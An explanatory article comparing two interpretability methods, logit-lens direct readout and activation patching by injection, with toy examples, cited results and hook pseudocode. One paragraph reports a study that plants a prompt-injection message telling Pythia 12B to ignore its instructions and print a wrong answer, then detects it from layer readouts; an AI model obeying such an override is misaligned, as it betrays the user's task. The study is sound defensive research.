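# Measuring what a transformer's intermediate layer predicts by direct readout and by full-forward injection

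## What it can mean for an intermediate layer to predict something

A transformer language model produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it passes the input through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and converts only the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next piece. Researchers often want a prediction from earlier in the stack, such as after layer 10 of 28. There are two main ways to get one. Direct readout skips the remaining layers and sends layer 10's output straight to the final conversion step. Full-forward injection places a set of numbers into the model at layer 10, runs the remaining layers, and records the final output.

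Direct readout and full-forward injection both produce a probability distribution over the same vocabulary, and either distribution can be described as what the layer "predicts". But the two procedures measure different things. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) examines whether anyone can store a model's internal states without giving away the user's text. In it, Bell warns that the two procedures can give opposite results on the same model.

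### From text to probabilities

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for teaching these methods to non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small, 4,096 in Mistral-7B), and each layer updates the vector at every token position. This produces a grid of vectors, one for each layer and position, as shown in *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page on model internals. Each vector in the grid is a *layer state*, written h. Software that captures a layer's output gets the states for all positions at once. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, the captured array holds one vector per token of the prompt.

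A layer does not overwrite the state it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + update

Direct readout is possible because residual addition keeps the state the same width at every depth. The output layers built to read the final state can therefore also take an earlier one, though the result may not be meaningful.

Part of the update comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The other part comes from attention, which moves information between positions. To update position n, attention computes a query vector q from the state at n, and a key vector and a value vector from the state at every position up to and including n. With the keys stacked into a matrix K and the values into a matrix V,

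attention output = softmax(q · K / √d) · V

where d is the width of the vectors. The match between the query and each key sets a weight for that position, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Later positions never enter. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, point out that the keys and values are the only parts of a layer through which earlier tokens come in at all.

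After the last layer the model applies the *final norm*, which rescales the state. One common version, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies by a learned gain; LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Either way the vector's overall length drops out and its direction is what counts. Next comes the *unembedding*, a matrix U with one row per vocabulary token (50,257 rows in GPT-2). It gives each token a score, called a logit, which is high when the token's row lines up with the normalised state. Softmax, the function that also produced the attention weights, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

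probability of token v = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over the vocabulary

Lincroft and colleagues stress that the model does this at every position. Each token in a prompt therefore has its own prediction of what follows it. When the model writes text, it uses the prediction at the last position to choose the next token.

### The two measurements

Pick one layer and one position, and let h be the state there. Write F for the remaining layers, and *context* for the states at the other positions, which those layers also take in. The whole second half of the model is then

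p = softmax(U norm(F(h, context)))

Direct readout deletes F:

p_direct(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

Full-forward injection keeps F and gives it a state h′ of the experimenter's choosing:

p_inject(h′) = softmax(U norm(F(h′, context)))

Bell uses direct readout to ask what distribution the state predicts if one treats it as the final state, and injection to ask what distribution the full model produces when one disturbs its state at this layer. Bell writes both definitions for a projected state, which keeps only the part of h lying in a chosen set of directions. The definitions also apply to the unmodified state, because a projection can keep every direction.

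Comparing the resulting distributions takes a measure of distance, and the usual one is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. The order of the distributions matters, and Bell puts the clean run, in which nothing is replaced, first in the formula for a disturbed state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) does the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the clean run gives one token almost all the probability, a KL of 1 nat means that the other distribution gives that token about 37%, and a KL of 5 nats means that it gives the token less than 1%.

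A made-up model, small enough to work out by hand, illustrates the two formulas. Its vocabulary is *Rome* and *Paris*. Its states have two entries, the score for Rome and the score for Paris, in that order, and its final norm is RMSNorm with a gain of one. The state at the measured layer is (3, 4). The one remaining layer only adds the vector (5, 0), which it copies from the earlier position of the word "Colosseum", so the last state in the clean run is (8, 4). Suppose an experimenter sets the first entry of the measured state to zero, leaving (0, 4). The probability of *Rome* comes out as follows.

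| State at the measured layer | Direct readout | Full-forward injection |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), as the model computed it | 43% | 65% |
| (0, 4), first entry erased | 20% | 55% |

Direct readout ranks Paris first in both rows because it leaves out the (5, 0) that the remaining layer adds, while injection includes it and ranks Rome first in both. The two methods also give different estimates of how much the erasure matters. Injecting the edited state gives an output 0.02 nats from the clean output, whereas reading the same state out directly gives one 0.50 nats away. Direct readout of the untouched state was already 0.10 nats away. In a real model the update also depends on h itself, usually in ways nobody can write down, so one has to measure how the remaining layers respond to an edit.

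### Putting a state back unchanged

One cell of that table, the 65% in the top row, is no discovery. It is simply the model's ordinary output. If an experimenter takes h out of a run and puts it back in the same place, the remaining layers receive exactly what they would have received anyway:

p_inject(h) = softmax(U norm(F(h, context))) = p

This holds at every layer, so injecting unmodified states at layer 1, layer 2 and so on would give the same distribution each time and would not show a prediction taking shape.

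The identity is still useful for testing code. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often says a word after a prompt has forbidden it, Rana (2026) checks that a run with nothing replaced reproduces the original probability exactly. The first version of that paper had reused a stored state that earlier replacements had altered, so Rana had to rerun the experiments. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) run a similar check on nine mixture-of-experts models (models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks) by overwriting a run's internal values with its own recorded values. Passing such a test shows that the replacement code works, but not that the layer is unimportant, because the result would be the same at any layer, however important.

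Results that should match exactly can differ in practice because low-precision arithmetic adds noise. In Rana's main runs, processing the same prompt in different batches changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18 across 250 prompts. An injection effect of a few thousandths in such a setup could be only noise. Rana ran the exactness checks at higher precision.

Injection is therefore informative only if something differs from the clean run, such as the state, the prompt or the layers. Bell changes the state by projecting it before putting it back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the standard design, in which a state saved from a source run overwrites the corresponding state in a destination run on another prompt. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz change the layers by switching off attention from some layer upwards, so even an untouched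 state can lead to a different output.

Direct readout counts as a change to the layers. Belrose and colleagues write the final state as the intermediate state h plus the sum of all later updates, and obtain direct readout by setting those updates to zero. In that sense, direct readout is also an injection, of an unmodified state into a model whose remaining layers do nothing. It can therefore give a separate answer for each layer without changing the state, but the model never computes these answers in normal use, except at the last layer. No layers remain to be skipped there, so the readout has to equal the model's real output, which Rana verifies for every prompt.

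*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the usual description of direct readout as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. This description needs some caution because an ordinary model isn't built to stop there. The experimenter constructs the readout, and the survey itself classes it as correlational, not causal. The readout can still be very suggestive. On the Northeastern page, the readouts for "Miles Davis plays the" move from *thing* to *jazz* to *horn* to *trumpet*, which looks a lot like a model closing in on its answer. But the sequence alone cannot establish whether the later layers used *horn* or whether it is a by-product of decoding a half-finished vector. Lincroft and colleagues describe this as the distinction between what a model represents and what it uses.

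They also apply both measurements to a single state, taken at the token "Tower" after layer 20 in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Direct readout ranks *France* first and *Paris* third. When they inject the state at the same layer into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's output changes from *Rome* to *Paris*. These results are compatible because direct readout decodes the state on its own, while injection shows what the model outputs after the remaining layers process that state in a prompt that should be completed with a city.

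### What the other positions contribute

The Eiffel Tower example also shows how much depends on position. Direct readout uses only one vector. The remaining layers also use the states at earlier positions, which may still hold much of the information that determines the output.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this on three 32-layer models with 194 questions like "What is the capital of Italy?" They replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. When they made the swap in roughly the bottom two thirds of the layers, the models answered *Paris*. In the top third, the swap had no effect and the answer stayed *Rome*, presumably because the needed information had already reached the position that produces the answer. So in the lower layers, at least some of the information that determines the answer has not yet moved from the country's name to the end of the prompt,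 and a direct readout at the last position cannot detect it.

For the same reason, an injection can have little effect. Rana ran each question with and without an instruction forbidding the obvious answer. In the run with the instruction, Rana then replaced the state at the position where the answer begins with the corresponding state from the other run. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. Rana's explanation is that later layers can still read the instruction from its own positions, so replacing one early state removes very little. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the instruction plays no part before layer 18. At layer 27, the last, the same replacement raised the word's probability by 0.38 in the cases where the model had obeyed. *KVComm* (2025), which removes or keeps the states of single tokens in two Llama models, likewise finds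 that the last token's state matters most in the later layers.

A single state can still contain a lot of information. Bell cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, in a decoder-only transformer (the usual kind for generating text), the state at the last position almost surely determines the entire prompt, meaning that no two prompts produce the same vector. For a state the model computed itself, one could therefore write F as a function of h alone, and Belrose and colleagues leave the context out of their formula. But information that is recoverable in principle may not be in a form that the unembedding can turn into the right token. F also can't be written as a function of h alone once an experimenter edits h. The edited vector need not match any prompt, while the states at the other positions still come from the real one, so the output of an injection depends on which prompt was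 running when h was edited.

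## Direct readout with the remaining layers skipped

How much of a layer state the unembedding can already turn into the right token is an empirical matter, and direct readout is the simplest way to find out. It takes one ordinary forward pass and four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the state at each layer and position of interest.
2. Apply the model's own final norm to a saved state.
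3. Multiply the result by the unembedding.
4. Apply softmax.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every layer gives a column of distributions for each token of the prompt. A full grid of 50,000-entry distributions is too large to read, so researchers usually reduce each cell to its top token, the rank of the model's final top token, or the KL divergence from the model's real output.

This procedure is the logit lens. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a general formula for the family of methods it belongs to:

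softmax(U norm(A h + b))

Here A is a matrix and b is a vector, both fitted to the layer being read. The logit lens is the case where A is the identity matrix and b is zero, so it needs no fitting.

### Why skipping layers amounts to zeroing their updates

Let h_k be the state that enters layer k, and u_k the update that layer k computes from it. Because each layer adds its update to the state it receives, the state after the last layer L is a sum:

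h_final = h_k + u_k(h_k) + u_(k+1)(h_(k+1)) + … + u_L(h_L)

The model's logits are U norm(h_final). If every update in the sum is zero, h_final equals h_k and the logits become U norm(h_k), which is direct readout. Belrose and colleagues define the logit lens this way.

Each update depends on the earlier ones because h_(k+1) contains u_k, so deleting a single update would change all the later ones. Direct readout avoids this complication by deleting all the updates.

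The derivation also assumes the "pre-LayerNorm" design used in most current models, in which each layer normalises a copy of its input and leaves the running sum unnormalised. Some older models normalise the sum itself after each addition, so their final state is not a plain sum of updates. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit lens is meant mainly for pre-LayerNorm models.

### What the final norm discards

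The toy model of *Rome* and *Paris* shows what step 2 does. Its unembedding is the identity matrix, so the two entries its RMSNorm outputs are the logits.

For the state (3, 4), the root mean square of the entries is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.54. Dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13), and softmax turns this into 43% for *Rome* and 57% for *Paris*. Now keep only the first entry. The state (3, 0) has a root mean square of 2.12, so it becomes (1.41, 0), which gives 80% and 20%. If the surviving entry were a hundred times smaller, the state would be (0.03, 0) with a root mean square of 0.0212, and dividing would again give (1.41, 0). The answer is still 80% and 20%. (Real software adds a tiny constant before dividing, which matters only for states very close to zero.)

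Direct readout therefore discards the state's length. This matters most when an experimenter has edited the state. A projection might remove 99% of a state's length, but the final norm would scale the remaining 1% back up to standard size, so it can still produce a confident prediction.

The remaining layers, by contrast, add their updates to the state at its actual size. In the toy model, the one remaining layer adds (5, 0). Shrinking the state from (3, 4) to (0.03, 0.04) leaves the direct readout at 43% for *Rome*, but injecting the shrunken state raises the output from 65% to 80%, because the layer's update is now much larger than the state.

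Sources differ in how they apply the norm. *Interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post that introduced the logit lens, plots states after the normalisation but before the learned gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* omits the norm from its formula. Without the norm, the toy states (3, 4), (3, 0) and (0.03, 0) would give *Rome* probabilities of 27%, 95% and 51%. Dividing by the root mean square multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it can't change which token ranks first, but the learned gain and LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean can. Probabilities and KL values from two studies are hard to compare unless both handled the norm in the same way.

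### The first results, on GPT-2

The logit lens became known through *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and its transpose to turn final vectors into logits, so vectors at both ends of the model correspond to recognisable tokens. The writer tested whether the vectors in between do too, using the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

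The readouts mostly made sense, though very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. The readouts converge on the model's output, whether or not that output is right. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout passed through "oreceptor" before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, although the real text continues with "billion".

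nostalgebraist also reported that the input token seemed to vanish at once. By KL divergence, the readout after the very first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. A commenter then pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance. Measured from the input instead, the jump was much smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of roughly 50,000. So the claim that GPT-2 discards its input at once was partly a product of which distribution went first in the formula.

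One of the post's examples shows how a readout can miss information the model has. The prompt mentions "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts *plasma* the second time, but the word stays far down the ranking at that position until the last few layers. At the position of the first *plasma*, the word stays unusually prominent in the readouts. Attention probably copied the information from that earlier position only in the late layers. nostalgebraist warned in the post that the logit lens shows only some of what the states contain.

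It is a little surprising that the method works at all. nostalgebraist points out that one could build a model with exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 in which every layer first rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the intermediate readouts would be gibberish. He suggests two reasons why trained models don't do this. Each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to leave most of the state unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies of training and don't guarantee that a given model will be readable.

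### Failures on other models

Other models were less readable. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to the post about a new notebook that covered models including GPT-Neo. The notebook used a modified decoder, which helped a great deal with some of them. According to Belrose and colleagues, the plain logit lens had failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, and the modified version kept the last layer and skipped only the others. This helped only in part, and they found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

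Belrose and colleagues find that direct readout also fails on BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT model. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token is often the input token, whereas GPT-2's readouts almost never look like the input. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report that early readouts from Llama 1 7B look irrelevant. They attribute this to early states that still resemble the input token's embedding. Llama 1 has separate matrices for input and output, so the unembedding turns such a state into an unrelated word. Depending on the model, an early-layer readout can therefore be a rough guess at the next token, a copy of the current one or noise.

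Even readouts that look sensible can be systematically biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the readout's probability for each vocabulary token over a large body of text and compared it with the average from the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits (about 2.8 to 3.5 nats), even with the last layer kept. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. A bias this large undermines the popular view that the model updates a belief layer by layer, because the readouts move in a predictable direction, which a rational forecaster's estimates shouldn't do.

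Belrose and colleagues attribute the problem partly to replacing the skipped layers' updates with zero. Later layers may add nearly the same vector on every input, and the model then comes to rely on this constant offset, which direct readout omits. If the toy model's last layer added (5, 0) on every prompt, reading out (3, 4) would understate *Rome* every time, and adding (5, 0) would correct the readout completely.

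The states also change format with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the state vary together (their covariance) at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the covariance drifts steadily as the layers get further apart. It often changes sharply at the final layer, whose format the unembedding is trained to decode. A few entries with enormous variance add to the mismatch, because they appear at some layers and not others. The norm example suggests one way these entries could distort the readout. If the state (3, 4) gains a third entry of 100 that neither token's logit uses, the root mean square rises to 58 and the readout flattens to almost exactly 50% for each token, although the two entries that the logits do use haven't changed.

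Both problems come from the training objective. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that ordinary training fits the output layers only to states from the last layer. It does not train the unembedding to read layer 10. The tuned lens, a fitted translator, corrects for the offset and the drift.

### Methods that rely on gradual convergence

Some techniques depend on readouts behaving in much the same way across models. DoLa, a method for making models more truthful, assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the later layers. It takes the direct readout from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen most since then. The early layer is the one whose readout differs most from the final distribution, and each token's new score is

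ln(final probability / early-layer probability)

with tokens excluded if their final probability is too low. The original tests covered only the Llama 1 family.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, including Llama 1, with the best settings chosen for each model. On the main accuracy measure of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 1 7B improved from 0.26 to 0.32 and Pythia 6.9B from 0.23 to 0.26. Five models didn't change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 0.44 to 0.39. On a second factuality test, Pythia's accuracy fell from 51% to 48%.

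The readouts suggest why. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues plot, correct and incorrect answers both have low probability through the early layers, and both probabilities start to rise at the same layer, so comparing the final distribution with an early one does little to separate them. This counts against DoLa's assumption more than against direct readout, which exposed the problem. Two steering methods based on injection also gave very variable results when the same researchers tried them on up to 36 models, so the unevenness is not unique to readouts.

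### Models trained to exit early

Some models skip the remaining layers in normal operation to save computation. For a single next token, this early exit is the same calculation as a direct readout. Elhoushi and colleagues measured how well Llama models predict text when stopped halfway, before and after further training designed to make early exit work. The table gives the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so lower is better.

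| Model | Last layer, ordinary model | Middle layer, ordinary model | Middle layer, after early-exit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.32 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.97 | 507 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.52 | 218,000 | 22.1 |

Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a per-token perplexity of about 128,000. The middle layer of the 8B model is only slightly better than that, and the 1B model does worse. Elhoushi and colleagues attribute the gap between the generations to Llama 3's being pretrained on more text.

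A poor distribution over all tokens can still rank a few options well. When the ordinary Llama 2 13B is stopped at its middle layer, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU falls from 55.2% to 49.2%. Its score on NaturalQuestions, where it has to write out the answer, falls from 31.5% to 0.6%. Choosing among four letters is far easier than choosing among all tokens, and one wrong token in a written answer can make the rest wrong.

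The extra training has two parts. It randomly skips layers, later ones more often, so that the model depends less on them. It also sends intermediate states through the shared final norm and unembedding and penalises wrong predictions there:

total loss = sum over layers of (weight of layer × prediction loss at that layer)

The weights add up to one and are larger for later layers. Applying the penalty at every layer on every step slowed training and reduced the last layer's accuracy, so Elhoushi and colleagues apply it to only some layers at a time.

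During inference, the early layers draft several tokens, and the full model checks them together and keeps those up to the first disagreement. Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times. Some models became less accurate, with Llama 3 8B's full-depth MMLU score falling from 66.5% to 60.5%.

For a model trained like this, "what the model would predict if it stopped here" literally describes the direct readout. The training changed both the states and the output layers to suit each other, so the low perplexities in the last column don't show that the original Llama models already had these predictions in their intermediate states.

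### Costs, and uses that need no intervention

Direct readout needs no training, labelled data or second prompt, and one forward pass supplies the states for every layer. However, projecting each state onto the vocabulary adds computation. In GPT-2 Small, each readout takes 50,257 × 768, or about 39 million, multiplications. Reading all 12 layers at one position takes about 460 million, nearly four times the model's parameter count. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a 32,000-token vocabulary, reading every layer takes about 0.6 times as many multiplications as the model has parameters. Comparing the logits of just two candidate answers avoids nearly all of this computation because it uses only two rows of the unembedding.

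Direct readout can help estimate how much computation a prediction needs. Elhoushi and colleagues applied it to a coding prompt in Llama 1 7B and found that a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average. Even a perfect rule for stopping early would therefore save only about a quarter of the computation on that prompt. The predicted token can also change from layer to layer and then change back. For one token, the readout gave *range* as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to *range*.

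Belrose and colleagues measure an example's difficulty by its *prediction depth*, the layer after which the model's top prediction no longer changes. In Pythia 12B, they compared this depth with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each example. With direct readout, the correlation was positive on nine of eleven tasks, reaching 0.62 on one, and negative on the other two, at −0.10 and −0.34. With the tuned lens, it was positive on all eleven. Prediction depth measured by direct readout may therefore reflect the readout's errors as much as the example's difficulty.

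Readouts can also help detect attacks. Belrose and colleagues added a message to multiple-choice prompts that told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer and fitted outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates an attacked prompt as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the five tasks where the tuned lens scored at or near 1.00, the better of two detectors using direct readout scored between 0.78 and 1.00. Such a detector can work without any causal claim about the layers, as long as the two sorts of prompt reliably differ. Decoding into the vocabulary may also be unnecessary, because a baseline that only measured how far a middle-layer state lay from normal ones scored 1.00 on all five tasks.

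The same test is harder on some other tasks. In a 70-billion-parameter model, Pettyjohn and colleagues got 0.68 from direct readout on ARC-Easy and 0.56 on SciQ, two sets of science questions. Fitted translators raised these to 0.80 and 0.67.

Readouts are a less dependable guide to where to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues used fitted translators to find where toxic words showed up most strongly inside an 8-billion-parameter model, then edited the model at each kind of location. The ranking of locations by toxicity in the readout had a correlation of −0.43 with their ranking by how much editing reduced toxicity. The outputs of the feed-forward networks showed the least toxicity, but editing them reduced the toxicity of the model's text the most. The inputs to those networks showed a great deal, and editing them made the text more toxic.

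## Full-forward injection through a hook

Pettyjohn and colleagues could find out which edits reduce toxicity only by making them. Full-forward injection tests a layer state in the same way.

The usual tool is a forward-pass hook, a function that the software calls each time a chosen layer finishes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe a Python library built around two types of hook. A getter saves a state, and a setter overwrites it. In outline, an injection looks like this:

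```
clean = run(model, prompt)              # save the output and the layer's states
new = edit(clean.states[layer])         # or take new values from another run

function hook(states):
    states = copy(states)
    states[positions] = new[positions]
    return states

handle = attach(hook, layer)
injected = run(model, prompt)           # the remaining layers run as usual
remove(handle)

effect = compare(clean.output, injected.output)
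```

In the second run, the layers below the hook produce the same states as before. The hook then changes the states at the chosen positions. The states at other positions stay the same at that layer, but in the layers above, attention can carry the edit to any later position.

Each edit requires its own run, so injection takes far more compute than direct readout. Wu and colleagues reproduce a well-known experiment on GPT-2 XL by looping over 48 layers and 7 token positions, for a total of 336 runs for each type of internal value they test.

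### What to inject

The choice of replacement determines what the experiment measures.

| Replacement | Injected state | What the output can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | Whether the output depends on anything in the state |
| Mean | average of h over many prompts | Whether it depends on how this state differs from a typical one |
| Another input's state | h from a second prompt | Whether it depends on what differs between the prompts |
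| Projection | P h | Whether the directions that P keeps are enough to preserve the output |
| Added direction | h + s v | Whether a push of size s along v changes the output |

Suppose one entry of the state equals 5 on every prompt and the later layers rely on it. Setting the entry to zero may wreck the output, which would show that the model needs it. Setting it to its mean changes nothing, since the entry doesn't distinguish one prompt from another. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider using the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model.

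Injecting a state from another input allows a narrower test. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Injecting states from "The Louvre is in" helps find where the model processes the landmark, and injecting states from an Italian version of the prompt helps find where it stores the language. But the test misses the parts of the model that process what the two prompts share. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about who leads which country won't reveal the parts that determine that the answer should be a country.

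The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose the correct answer requires both A and B. Putting a corrupted A into a clean run breaks the answer, but putting a clean A into a corrupted run doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, the corrupted A doesn't break the answer and the clean A does restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat a swap into the clean run as a test of whether a state is necessary, and a swap into the corrupted run as a test of whether it is sufficient.

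Real models do contain such alternatives. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of layers that let two 8-billion-parameter models recall a fact. For most facts, it finds at least one other set that also works. Later components can also compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one (self-repair). An injection that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the state.

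A projection puts nothing in place of what it erases. A variant that Bell calls component substitution fills the gap with values from elsewhere:

h′ = h − P h + P h_source

When adding a direction to the states, the experimenter must also choose its strength. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a study of language models that take image input, multiplies the average length of the states by a chosen fraction α and adds a vector of that length in the chosen direction at each selected position. The same α then gives the same relative change at every layer. In one group of models, directions that worked for reading information had no effect on the output at any strength, so the paper treats successful steering as supporting evidence for its readout method, not as proof.

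### An example in which the two measurements disagree

A model with two tokens, *yes* and *no*, shows how direct readout and injection can rank the same edits in opposite orders. The model has no final norm and its unembedding is the identity matrix, so the first coordinate of the final state is the logit for *yes* and the second is the logit for *no*. The state at the measured layer is (2, 1). The one remaining layer adds the first coordinate to the second, so the clean run ends at (2, 3).

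In the table, each KL value compares an edited result with the unedited result of the same procedure.

| State at the measured layer | Logits by direct readout | KL | Logits after the remaining layer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), unedited | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 3) | 0 |
| (0, 1), first coordinate zeroed | (0, 1) | 0.46 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 0), second coordinate zeroed | (2, 0) | 0.08 | (2, 2) | 0.11 |

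The first coordinate's measured effect is more than five times the second's under direct readout, but zero under injection.

Erasing the first coordinate has zero effect on the output because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. That coordinate adds 2 to *yes* directly and 2 to *no* through the remaining layer, so erasing it lowers both logits by 2, and *no* keeps its probability of 73%. Erasing the second coordinate lowers only *no*, and the output becomes an even split.

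The remaining layer's whole update comes from the first coordinate. The last column is still zero because the two contributions happen to cancel.

The choice of baseline can also change the ranking. The readout of (0, 1) has a KL of 0 from the model's real output, and the readout of (2, 0) has a KL of 1.01, so direct readout now ranks the coordinates the same way as injection. But the readout of the unedited state is 0.46 nats from the real output, so these figures mix the effect of the edit with the readout's own error.

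### One position or many

Injecting at a single position is the closest comparison with direct readout, but the unedited states at other positions can then offset part of the edit's effect.

Replacing the states at every position with those from another prompt of the same length reproduces that prompt's output, whichever layer they are injected at. To learn where information is, one has to replace the states at only some positions.

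Garg and Beck (2026) used this method in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* to study how models handle damaged input. They ran a damaged prompt, replaced the states at some positions with those from the undamaged version, and measured how much the correct token's logit changed. In a small 10-layer model trained on number sequences, restoring a state at a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring one at an undamaged position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Testing only one position could miss most of this shift across positions.

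An injection can also hold a state fixed over several layers. Hochman and colleagues take the state at an entity's name after some layer and copy it into all the higher layers at the same position. The model stops processing the name but goes on processing the rest of the prompt, so this method falls between direct readout and ordinary injection. In their illustration, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the state after layer 9 was enough for the model to answer *German*. For most facts, the model didn't need to process the name beyond the early to middle layers.

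### Measuring the change

KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so it suits comparisons with direct readout and doesn't require a known right answer. However, it doesn't show which tokens gained or lost probability, and it includes changes unrelated to the task.

A logit difference is more specific. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as *Paris* minus *Rome*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put clean states into corrupted runs and scale the result:

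effect = (injected difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

An effect of 0 means the injection restored none of the difference, and 1 means it restored all of it. An edit that raises both answers' logits equally scores 0, which is usually what the experimenter wants. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this measure can give false positives. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so an injection that simply breaks the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

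Probabilities are easier to explain but can hide effects. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda found a clear example in GPT-2 Small, which has two attention heads that push down the right answer. (A head is one of several units in a layer that each compute attention separately.) The corrupted runs gave the right answer an average probability of only 3%, so putting back one head's clean output could lower it by at most 3 points. Both heads stood out when measured by logit difference, but only one did when measured by probability.

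Top-token agreement, the share of prompts on which the most likely token stays the same, is even cruder. A large shift may leave the top token unchanged, while a tiny one may change it if two tokens are nearly tied. In the yes/no example, erasing the second coordinate produces an exact tie, so the agreement score depends on how the software breaks the tie.

### Two checks and some common errors

Putting the clean state back must give a KL of 0, apart from rounding error. This check catches states saved from the wrong layer or position, but not a hook that never runs, because that also leaves the output unchanged.

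A check with an edited state does catch this. After the last layer, injection and direct readout are the same calculation:

p_inject(h′) = softmax(U norm(h′)) = p_direct(h′)

One can inject a half-erased state at the last layer's output and compare the resulting distribution with the direct readout of the same state. The two should match each other and differ from the clean output. This check also detects a hook that edits a layer's input instead of its output, and mistakes with the final norm.

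Several errors are common:

- Layer and token numbers usually start at zero. In the *pyvene* paper, a code comment calls index 3 the third token, although the word at that index is *Spain*, the fourth. Some tokenizers also insert a start token, which shifts every position by one.
- "Layer 8" can mean the state entering the layer or the state leaving it. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* edits the state entering the layer, whereas the definitions used here refer to the state after it.
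- In PyTorch, the software that most of these experiments use, a hook that builds a new state but forgets to return it changes nothing.
- Without a copy, an edit may also alter the saved clean state, as happened in the first version of Rana's paper.
- A hook left attached makes the next clean run an edited one.
- During text generation, a hook runs again for every new token. Wu and colleagues note that a hook runs each time the software calls its component, and *pyvene* keeps count so that an edit happens only at the intended step.
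- Prompts of different lengths don't line up. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for models that score other models' answers, cuts the source states to the length of the target and copies the overlapping positions. An extra word near the start would still put every later state in the wrong place. Garg and Beck avoid the problem in the pretrained models by injecting only after replacements and misspellings, not after deletions or insertions.
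- Some software applies the final norm before returning the last state. The GPT-2 example in the *pyvene* paper multiplies such a state directly by the unembedding. Normalising it again would give the wrong logits.

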